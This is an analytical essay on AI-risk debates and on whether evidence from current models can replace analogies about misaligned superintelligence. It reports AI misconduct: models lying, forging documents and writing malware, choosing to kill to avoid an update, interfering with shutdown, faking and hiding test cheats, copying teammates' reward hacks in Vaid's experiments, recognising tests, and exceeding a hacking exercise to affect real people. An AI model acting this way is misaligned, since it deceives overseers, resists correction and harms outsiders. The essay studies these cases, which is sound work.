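The day after the debate, Hotz wrote on his blog, geohot, that MIRI had shown that a special class of programs could cooperate by reading each other's source code. He was 99 per cent sure that two complex systems in the real world could not do so in limited time, and he said that handing over his source code was the last thing he would want to do in a negotiation. One viewer suggested that each AI could submit a separate negotiating program and keep its own workings private. Others asked how an AI would know that the code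 it had read was the code being run, and what would make anyone honour the result. A 2013 tournament for such programs is hardly encouraging, since a program that chose at random won, though many of the entries were faulty.

The debate had produced a good question, whether AIs could cooperate with each other, but it was not a crux for both men. When Patel asked why any of this would save people even if Hotz was right, Hotz described a future of AIs endlessly fighting one another over resources, and said he was fine with it. Mowshowitz could not understand this, because that future has no people in it in the long run. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's response, similarly argues that AIs that never cooperate with each other need not be friendly to humans. Hotz's hope of fighting back with AIs on his side would be much weaker if AIs could cooperate, but Yudkowsky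 could still expect people to die in the crossfire if they couldn't.

Hotz opens his blog post with a different crux, though he says he is only guessing. He thought the debate depended on whether future AIs will be more like formal systems, whose behaviour one can prove things about, or like the unreadable tables of numbers in today's neural networks. The two questions are connected because, if AIs stay unreadable, they will find it hard to prove anything about one another and so probably can't escape the prisoner's dilemma. On this account, the question he asked at 50 minutes was more fundamental to the disagreement than the one he celebrated at 84 minutes.

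### Miessler's complaint

The technology writer Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that such debates never isolate the disagreement. He wanted the speakers to find one point of disagreement, state their positions on it, listen to the rebuttal, and decide whether they had resolved it before continuing or moving to the next point. Instead, he said, they produced 39 versions of the second step, stating their positions. He compared the result to a martial arts film in which nobody simply hits anyone.

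His complaint fits the notes fairly well. Hotz usually changed the subject after an answer, and Mowshowitz wished Hotz had gone deeper in the few cases where Yudkowsky's reply was not fully convincing. The alien exchange and the metaphor of the suns did isolate a point of disagreement, but the speakers rarely took Miessler's fourth step, which is to decide whether they had resolved it.

Miessler's model of a better debate has a tidy structure, but it again relies on a comparison with evolution. One speaker would say that there is no reason to expect AIs to develop goals, and the other would answer that climbing the evolutionary ladder produces goals, so we can expect the same from AI. Miessler found this answer "rock solid", but the speakers would still have to ask whether training favours goals for the same reasons that natural selection did.

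Miessler argued against Yudkowsky with a hypothetical scenario rather than an analogy. He imagined someone using an AI agent to hire a swarm of drones and kill an activist in Trafalgar Square, followed within two days by similar attacks around the world. He argued that governments would react at once because early failures of this kind are highly visible. Whether the first serious failures will be this visible is one of the candidate cruxes, and a sceptic and a proponent could discuss it without first agreeing on what AI resembles.

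### Patel and Yudkowsky on what people want

Patel interviewed Yudkowsky for about four hours in April 2023. About 24 minutes in, Patel claimed that humans have not drifted very far from what evolution selected them for, since most people still want children, have them and care for their relatives.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody had yet made parents a better offer. He imagined offering to replace their children's DNA with a sturdier material carrying completely rewritten information, which would make the children healthier and a bit smarter but still similar to their parents. Parents who accepted would get more of what they want from having children without passing on any of their genes. He thought many people would accept, and that smarter people would be more likely to.

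Patel first suggested that a gene made of another material would do just as well, but Yudkowsky pointed out that in his example nobody copies the genes. Patel then said that most people would refuse the offer. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose all their friends were doing it. Patel admitted he would accept the offer for his own children, and Yudkowsky complained about having to argue with people who existed only in Patel's mind. He added that Patel could use PCR, a laboratory method for copying DNA, to make a gallon jar of his own DNA, and evidently wasn't doing so.

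By now they were disagreeing about the source of the analogy and had not yet asked whether AI resembled it. Patel relied on what people do today and Yudkowsky on what they would do with options they don't yet have, so no fact about the present could settle the disagreement. Much later they considered a Twitter poll. Even a perfect poll would have measured only how attached people are to DNA, and Yudkowsky pointed out that his followers, especially those who would read a 4,000-character tweet, were hardly typical.

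Patel and Yudkowsky discussed AI itself for about three of the thirteen minutes. Patel argued that developers work deliberately and in small steps, and can partly see what they are doing. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was being careful yet. Patel thought the simplest result of training a model on people's ratings would be a model that really was what the raters wanted. Yudkowsky asked whether it might instead learn to manipulate the raters into giving it a thumbs up. When Patel suggested removing any AI that sought power, as a tribe might kill its most dangerous members, Yudkowsky said this works better on minds that are stupider than you and that stay in the environment where you bred them.

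Patel and Yudkowsky could have pursued any of these claims about AI, but Patel went back to the fact that people are still having children and said we should expect the future to look like what we see now. Yudkowsky said that by this reasoning the calendar would never show 2024, since it never had before. Patel answered that we have strong reasons to expect the next year to arrive, and that human preferences are less predictable than dates. The exchange was a small example of the dispute between the outside view and the inside view. It ended unresolved when Patel said they would see when the technology was available and asked about language models instead.

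### Comparisons that worked better

Twelve minutes into the same interview, Patel had proposed that an AI trained on human writing would start with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky asked whether an actor who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer becomes Buffy. Patel thought a child was a better comparison, because a child whose parents tell it to be nice will probably become nice rather than keep up an act for 20 years. Yudkowsky said his parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew and he had only learned to pretend. Patel noted that most people stay in the religion of their childhood. Yudkowsky answered that surviving religions are the ones that keep their members, and that a religion brought by aliens would lose far more members.

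Less than three minutes after Buffy came up, Patel and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about what training favours. Patel had moved from upbringing to the claim his comparison was meant to support, which was that a system that is nice is simpler than one that only pretends to be, so training should favour it. Yudkowsky replied that developers train a language model to predict everyone on the internet, which requires it to switch between characters rather than become any one of them.

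Patel conceded two points in the interview, both after the two-and-a-half-hour mark. In one, Yudkowsky asked whether he expected the world in the long run to be full of things that copy themselves or of intelligent things that design other intelligent things. Patel chose the second. Yudkowsky said that the scepticism people apply to the Rapture, the belief that Christians will suddenly rise to heaven, would rule out that enormous change too. Patel called this a really good point, although it left open how and when the change would happen. The exchange shows that an analogy can refute a general rule, in this case one that would have excluded all great changes.

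Patel's other concession followed a comparison he made himself. He said that spruce trees still exist after hundreds of thousands of years of general intelligence on Earth, so perhaps people would survive alongside AI in the same way. Yudkowsky asked what exactly the people of the future would be preserving. If they kept spruce trees, he said, they would do so for their own reasons and might not care whether the trees had diseases. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might keep them as they are now, still dying of cancer and old age, or decide that bacteria served its purpose equally well. Patel accepted that Yudkowsky had the better argument. They had concluded that an AI could find people useful or interesting without caring what they want.

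Patel then asked about dogs bred to be both smarter and friendlier. Yudkowsky said that trouble would start once the dogs were smart enough to understand that they were being bred, form opinions about it and deceive the breeder. He thought he might succeed given thousands of years and no ethics, but that OpenAI's plan for doing the same would get everyone killed. The analogy thus led to two claims, one about selecting minds that understand what you are doing and another about the competence of AI companies.

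Another analogy failed to clarify the disagreement, which emerged only after Yudkowsky asked a direct question. Patel imagined someone in the 1800s trying to predict the power of a fusion bomb by pointing at the Sun, and asked whether Yudkowsky saw what he meant. Yudkowsky said "Not necessarily" and asked what Patel thought someone ought to be able to predict. Patel said that anyone who understood intelligence should be able to say how AI's abilities would grow. Yudkowsky replied that the end point was much easier to predict than the path to it.

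Yudkowsky came closest to saying what would prove him wrong in an exchange where neither he nor Patel used an analogy. Patel suggested that alignment might turn out to be easier than expected. Yudkowsky said that most of his hope lay elsewhere, but he described one way it could happen, in which training on human ratings works well enough and the people in charge are cautious and know what to aim for. He did not expect this, but he had said clearly where a sceptic could look for evidence.

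### Klein and Yudkowsky, October 2025

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist and podcast host, interviewed Yudkowsky a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. According to listeners, Klein argued for optimism on the grounds that developers can already get AI systems to do roughly what people want most of the time, and can keep correcting the systems as they improve.

Listeners on a forum where most people know the arguments well disagreed about how Yudkowsky had done. One thought it close to the ideal interview for outsiders, because Klein covered all the main points without getting stuck on any of them. Another reported that his girlfriend's boss, who had no settled opinion beforehand, found it convincing. But one listener described "tearing my hair out" for most of the episode, because Yudkowsky seemed to answer Klein's questions with analogies that weren't clearly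 relevant. That listener's friend, a fan of Klein's, had said unprompted that he was lost.

One listener found the comparison with evolution persuasive because evolution had long been central to how they saw the world, but they thought most people learn about it once and rarely use it. An analogy explains the unfamiliar through the familiar. The students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments understood the story about the general, but an analogy with evolution won't help much if the listener has to learn about natural selection before learning about AI.

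Yudkowsky had more direct answers to Klein's hope of gradual correction. Another listener named two: nobody can retrain a superintelligence that doesn't want to be retrained, and it may be very hard to build one that allows people to switch it off. The listener said the two men didn't discuss either in depth. If that is right, Klein stated the claim at stake and the two men moved on without resolving it.

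Examples from real AI systems could also sidetrack a debate, even though they don't raise the question of whether a comparison fits the way analogies do. Yudkowsky mentioned a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, to make the point that nobody had programmed it to do so. A listener was uncomfortable that he had used the case for an abstract argument without saying that the boy had died. Yudkowsky also credited Anthropic with an experiment on deceptive behaviour, and a researcher at Redwood Research, where the work began, objected at some length.

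By 2025, debaters were discussing the comparison with evolution as a topic of its own. In a conversation between the writer Robert Wright and Liron Shapira, a proponent who hosts debates about AI risk, the NonZero Newsletter (2025) lists almost 12 minutes under "Yudkowsky's key Darwinian metaphor", about a quarter of the main episode. They may have spent that time using the analogy to explain the argument, or only explaining the analogy. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares published the day after Wright and Shapira recorded theirs, also lists the analogy among its questions.

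### Sceptics' comparisons with machines and earlier technologies

Sceptics' analogies had much the same strengths and weaknesses. On his blog, Hotz compared the rise of thinking machines to that of "muscle machines", which he described as slow and predictable. He gave figures. By his estimate all the world's computers could perform 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations per second), while all human brains together managed 160,000. He expected the machines' total to double every four years, and they had 16 doublings to go before they caught up:

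16 × 4 years = 64 years

This comparison is much better than calling AI another machine, because anyone can check the figures and see what would make the forecast wrong. But it only works if total computing power is a fair measure of what each side can do. Hotz wrote that it was unclear whether people or machines work together better and told readers to "consider that a wash". Yudkowsky had disputed this in the debate, where he accepted the point about total computing power but called it misleading because people combine their thinking so poorly.

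The history of muscle machines doesn't clearly favour Hotz either. The machines spread slowly enough for people to adapt, but the change ended badly for most working horses. Whether people would be in the position of the owners or the horses depends on who would control the new machines, which can't be determined from their rate of growth.

The same gap appears in broader comparisons with past technology. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, opens with the question of what kind of technology AI is. One possibility is an "alien mind" for which history is no guide, but Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies for us to have a road map. Framing the question as a choice between two comparisons invites a long dispute over which fits better. The episode's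 title is more useful because it is a claim about AI, that greater intelligence does not by itself bring power. LeCun's comparison with the turbojet likewise depended on whether engineers would have time to make improvements.

A comparison can work quickly when someone has stated the claim first, as a 2026 debate shows. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Igor argued that training a godlike AI might take more electrical power than there is. His opponent, Shapira, accepted that power might be the limit for now but expected AI to become more efficient than the human brain, just as a solar panel captures the Sun's energy more efficiently than a leaf. Igor asked how soon that would happen, without disputing the comparison, and Shapira began to make an estimate.

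The solar panel example shows only that engineers have outdone biology once. Hotz would probably have rejected the comparison, because he thinks the brain is already close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Yudkowsky estimated in their debate that the brain uses about a million times more than that. This disagreement, at least, was about a quantity that scientists can try to measure.

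### Why some exchanges stalled

Thirteen comparisons from the two 2023 conversations have a fairly clear outcome: the seven in the table and six from Patel's interview (human evolution, the actor and the child, the Rapture, spruce trees, dogs and the fusion bomb). In seven cases the speakers got to the underlying claim, in two they got stuck on whether the comparison fit, and in four they moved on. These are the comparisons that viewers or the speakers gave the most attention, so the share that led to the claim is probably lower among all the comparisons made. Still, the speakers seem to have had less trouble getting to the claim than staying with it, since only two of the seven cases led one of them to concede a point.

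Time may be part of the explanation. One of Klein's listeners thought that Yudkowsky did better in longer interviews, where he could fill in what the other person was missing. Patel's note for his interview, quoted in *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, advises people who want the crux to skip to the stretch between 2 hours 35 minutes and 3 hours 44, which starts an hour later than the point at which Hotz and Yudkowsky finished. But the passage on evolution lasted thirteen minutes and made no progress, whereas Ngo had found a crux with Yudkowsky within about a quarter of an hour of written conversation. Patel also spent the stretch he recommended going through a numbered list of reasons to doubt that AI would kill everyone, and the list may have helped as much as the extra time.

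A lack of agreed definitions explains the argument about corporations but little else. Hotz and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the prisoner's dilemma, which has an exact definition. Opening statements don't always keep a debate focused. In another 2023 debate, Hotz and Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who co-founded the research group EleutherAI, both began by stating their positions. Ten minutes after Leahy began his statement, which was about alignment and coordination, they were comparing living conditions in America and Somalia. Three minutes later they were discussing freedom and the aesthetics of life.

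There is better evidence that a moderator can help. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) transcribes the start of that debate, where Patel says he will "mostly stay out of the way". He did, but his two main interruptions were among the most productive moments. The first came after Hotz said an AI would build a shell of solar collectors around the Sun before it bothered with people. Patel asked why it wouldn't kill him afterwards, and Hotz said that would be a problem for future generations. The answer shows that Hotz and Yudkowsky were partly judging different outcomes, since a slow extinction hardly counted against Hotz's view. The second was his question about why quarrelling AIs would save anyone.

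Patel did the same when he interviewed Yudkowsky. Patel argued that methods for aligning one model had carried over to the next, and Yudkowsky said the entire analogy failed. Patel asked him to explain how. Yudkowsky said that the larger models had developed new kinds of failure, and Patel replied that developers had still learned from the earlier ones. By then they were discussing how well lessons from one generation of AI apply to the next. Pressing for an explanation doesn't always work, though. By some listeners' accounts, Klein, who is also an experienced interviewer, did not get a clear answer.

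The roles of the two sides probably also mattered. Mowshowitz noted that Hotz drove the discussion by raising challenges while Yudkowsky defended a fixed position. Hotz seemed to think that people would be safe if he refuted any step in Yudkowsky's scenario, but that would follow only if the argument depended on that step. Yudkowsky said several times that his argument required neither tiny diamond robots nor a sudden leap in ability, so Hotz could win those points without changing the conclusion.

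Hotz and Yudkowsky never agreed on whether the speed of AI progress mattered. Hotz repeatedly said that they both expected slow progress, and Yudkowsky replied each time that he did not agree but didn't consider it a crux. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* criticises them for passing over the subject too quickly. Hotz thought slow progress would leave time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky had seen the people working on it and did not believe they would solve it in the time they were likely to have. Speed, like the prisoner's dilemma, therefore mattered more to one man's conclusion than to the other's, but neither asked what would change his opponent's mind.

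Patel's interview went better when the roles were reversed and he, the sceptic, had to defend a picture of his own. Near the three-hour mark, he said that an AI might have many possible goals under which people would flourish. Yudkowsky told him to name three, or even one. Patel suggested that it might keep us in a zoo, withdrew the word when Yudkowsky asked whether that was flourishing, and soon arrived at the spruce trees. They examined the details of his picture, and he made concessions.

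*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a more recent conversation, between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, in which neither man had the fixed role of defender and the disagreement was fairly easy to find. Patel expected a debate, but they agreed on far more than he had thought. They differed mainly over the chance that AI research would speed itself up enough to produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. They also differed over how well future AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that most current ones seem fairly nice. Both men forecast AI for a living and were used to giving probabilities, unlike most debaters.

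## Whether evidence from current AI systems can replace analogies

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that most current AI systems seem fairly nice. Some critics think such evidence should replace analogies altogether. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu made the strongest case for this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The three critics complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is one. The chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals includes about 800 words on two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 on an invented company called Galvanic but, by their account, "effectively zero empirical research". They want a theory that also makes checkable predictions about weaker systems, though they don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use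 AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. The critics argue that if Yudkowsky and Soares can explain this away, no observation could count against them.

### What good behaviour can show

In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's everyday friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers train it until it sounds friendly. The critics answer that you could doubt anyone this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

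Some invented numbers show where the two sides part. Let p be the probability that an AI has dangerous goals, before anyone has seen how it behaves. Suppose it would behave well throughout ordinary use with a probability of 0.99 if its goals were harmless and 0.95 if they were dangerous, because training rewards good behaviour in both cases. Once people have seen it behave well, the probability of dangerous goals is:

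0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.99(1 − p))

Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 ends at 0.49, and someone who starts at 0.01 stays at about 0.01. People trust the coworker mainly because they have known many coworkers and hardly any poisoners. Nobody has a similar record of AIs that could have seized power and chose not to. The cookie analogy therefore assumes the low starting probability that the critics need to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to defend their high one.

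A test is more informative if an AI with harmless goals and one with dangerous goals would respond differently. If the harmless AI would pass 95 per cent of the time and the dangerous one 30 per cent, a pass would lower the estimated probability that an AI is dangerous from 0.5 to 0.24. But if the dangerous AI could recognise the test and passed 90 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall only to 0.49. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists among its limitations that models may notice more often than the company believes that they are being tested.

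### Whether the case is untestable

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that some dangerous behaviour won't appear, or will be very easy to correct, until systems are much more capable. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way to deceive trainers that today's models can't carry out, that is a reason to worry about models that could. They added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as artificial. The commenter still considered arguments from logic and structure valid ways to learn about the future.

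An argument from structure works out what follows from how something is built, and it needs no analogy. One example is the argument that an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. But a valid argument is only as certain as its premises, and logic alone can't establish the premise about goals.

Another commenter gave an example of how structure and evidence can work together. In a 1998 paper, researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a target. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not punish it for moving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight section. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Anyone who had looked closely at those rewards could have predicted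 similar behavior without comparing the cyclist or the robot to an animal.

The commenter meant to deny Yudkowsky credit for predicting such failures, since other people had known about them for years. The example also shows that at least part of the argument about goals makes predictions people can check. The critics accept that reward hacking is a real concern, but they think no one can test the further step from exploiting a flaw to wanting something that would kill everyone.

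Yudkowsky and Soares invite part of this complaint because they treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence and misbehaviour as a sign of an AI's real goals. They have some justification, since misbehaviour that persists despite training towards friendliness is more revealing. But they also write that lessons from today's language models may not carry over to superintelligence. If so, both friendly behaviour and misbehaviour in today's models are weaker evidence about superintelligence.

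### Six behaviours and two readings

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six cases that look, to Yudkowsky and Soares, just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models chose, or at least acted out choosing, to kill a person to avoid an update.
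- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard coding tasks. One user said that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

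The critics read the same list and found every item "distinctly human". They point out that Hitler was a real person and was extremely antisemitic. So even with real data, the two sides returned to disputing what AI resembles.

Part of the problem is that Yudkowsky and Soares compared their theory with only one rival, the view that AIs are easy to make nice. The six cases count against that view, but they don't help decide whether AIs have alien drives or human ones, because neither side has said what its reading rules out. People have done almost everything at some time, and language models learn from writing about all of it, so a critic can find a human precedent for nearly any misdeed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect drives too peculiar for anyone to guess, and such drives could also explain nearly any misdeed.

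There may also be no hidden drive. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, investigated a well-known result in which models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down. He found that they were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. Some reasoned that they had to finish a set of maths problems and couldn't if they were switched off.

To separate the two readings, someone would have to find cases where they lead to different predictions. Three possible tests are:

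| Test | If the drives are human-like | If the drives are alien |
|---|---|---|
| Change what teammates seem to approve of, but not what earns a pass | Behaviour changes much as it would in people | Behaviour changes little |
| Look for lasting preferences that no human shares | They are rare | They are common |
| Leave stories of a particular misdeed out of the training data | The misdeed becomes rarer | It continues if it still earns a reward |

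The second test has only scattered examples, but they are better evidence for the alien reading than the six cases are. According to the supplement, GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other language models judge delightful, and models left to talk to one another drift into very strange gibberish. The critics discuss only a related point about jailbreaks, odd inputs that make a model ignore its rules. They see no reason to expect that a superintelligence would face inputs chosen to make it misbehave, although people already choose such inputs for every new model. Neither side cites anyone who has tried the third test.

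### Vaid's experiments on cheating

The set of experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) comes closest to the first test. Research on conformity has found that people break a rule more readily after seeing someone else break it with approval. Vaid therefore expected AI agents to do the same, and recorded a prediction before each of 17 experiments.

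Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected". There were 20,111 agents in all, and four-fifths of them ran on a single OpenAI model. The main results come from several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little:

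| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30 per cent of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

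Approval did make cheating spread, and the human-like reading would have been weakened if it had not. But a message in which the cheater recommended the trick to teammates made no difference. And when agents working alone read one sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, although they had nobody to imitate. Vaid's second explanation is that agents saw a method that worked in the record, and language models readily copy methods. A system that cared only about passing would probably behave in much the same way, so the results don't rule out the alien reading either.

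The results are more useful for judging whether developers can spot a flaw before it matters, a question that doesn't depend on what AI resembles. Most of these agents would have looked honest to anyone who tested them one at a time. Vaid recommends that developers also test agents that can see the graded work of others.

The critics can cite Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence that developers can fix such flaws. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, whereas an earlier Claude model is on Yudkowsky and Soares's list for faking tests. This fits the critics' claim that companies make AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and patching them, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But this is only one comparison, and the tests differed. Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so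 good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

The experiments don't show that the agents acquired a lasting goal. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 per cent against 32), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

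Knowing for certain whether an AI's drives are human or alien might not settle the claim about goals. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. The critics find human-like drives more reassuring. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept AIs that are morally similar. But the behaviour they call human includes blackmail and killing, so they have to add that it is rare. Its rarity is the better argument, because people can measure how often an AI does such things and in what circumstances.

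### Capability and speed

Evidence has already replaced some analogies about AI capability. A proponent no longer needs the analogy of a solar panel outperforming a leaf, or a human outthinking a chimpanzee, to show that machines can exceed experts. Chess and Go programs had shown this for games, and AI now does a good deal of the work of developing AI. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, according to a critic's list of facts about Anthropic reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

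When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether AI would speed up its own progress, they had to rely on analogies to farming, industry and the origin of life. People can now argue about a measurement instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research.

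If the pace stays at double, progress that would have taken three years will take one and a half. That matters to anyone who, like the LessWrong reader with the three-year estimate, takes comfort from a long period of near-human AI. Doubled progress is still far slower than the takeover within days that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky's argument. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

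Current AI systems cannot replace the chimpanzee analogy as an illustration of a very large lead in capability, because none of them yet has such a lead over people.

### Low risk, and the reason for it

Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It had previously called the risk very low, according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, three METR researchers agreed that the risk was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher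 risk.

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A sceptic can correctly cite the conclusion that the risk was low, and a proponent can correctly cite the reason, which is that the models did not yet satisfy the capability claim. That reason leaves the goals claim open, and the reassurance it offers will weaken as models improve. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

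One incident shows how hard it is to infer an AI system's goals from its actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. A proponent may take the incident as evidence that the model ignores limits when they get in its way, while a sceptic may put it down to a poorly contained test.

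Anthropic has had trouble with this distinction itself. According to Mowshowitz, it told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. People can at least investigate such a disagreement by repeating the exercise with clearer limits and checking whether the model stays within them. Nobody can rerun the human past to test the ice cream analogy.

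### From present systems to ones nobody can correct

Someone can accept the encouraging evidence and still be worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future systems. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long and informed reflection over what an average person would want after the same reflection. His disagreement with the three critics is mostly about how far today's results apply to future systems.

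Both sides have used analogies to argue about whether slow AI development would help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would not, because dragons that you tried to enslave would roast you once grown, however long they took to grow. The critics object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. But the critics' own comparison is with humans who don't exist either, genetically engineered over many generations to be much smarter. These humans would pass through intermediate stages in which people could notice problems.

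Evidence from current AI systems can be more useful here than analogies to dragons or engineered humans, because developers can record what they find in one generation of models and check whether it holds in the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues, in part, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that findings have a 0.95 probability of carrying over from each generation to the next. After ten generations without any checks, the chance that they still hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If developers test every generation and correct the errors they find, those errors needn't build up, and only the step from the last tested generation to the next remains uncertain.

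The last step is to a system that people could no longer correct. If it resembles the previous nine, 0.95 is a fair estimate. But an AI that had been behaving well to avoid correction would have a reason to change its behavior at that point, and the earlier steps would contain no example of such a change. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models' capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

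Treating the last step like the others is therefore an argument by analogy, with today's models as the source and the uncorrectable system as the target. They are a much better source than a chimpanzee, since people can experiment on them and the target may be trained the same way. But nobody can correct the target, and by Bartha's standard that difference could defeat the argument. Answering this objection would require evidence that models behave well for reasons other than the prospect of correction.

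The alternative is to develop a theory of what training produces, test it on present systems, and then apply it to later ones. Two people in an online discussion came close to identifying what such a theory would have to explain. One thought that today's models work mostly by trained habit. Such a model writes software when asked, and it might follow an argument for taking over the world without acting on it. A model that instead searched for whatever action made the software most likely to get written could include taking over among its options. This person saw no strong reason why developers could not keep AI working mostly by habit as it became more capable.

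The second person replied that somebody would then build a stronger system that plans towards a goal, because such planning wins wherever competition is fierce. Researchers can test the claim about habit by checking whether models rely on habit less as they improve. The second person's evidence for their claim about competition came from markets, biology and conflicts between people.
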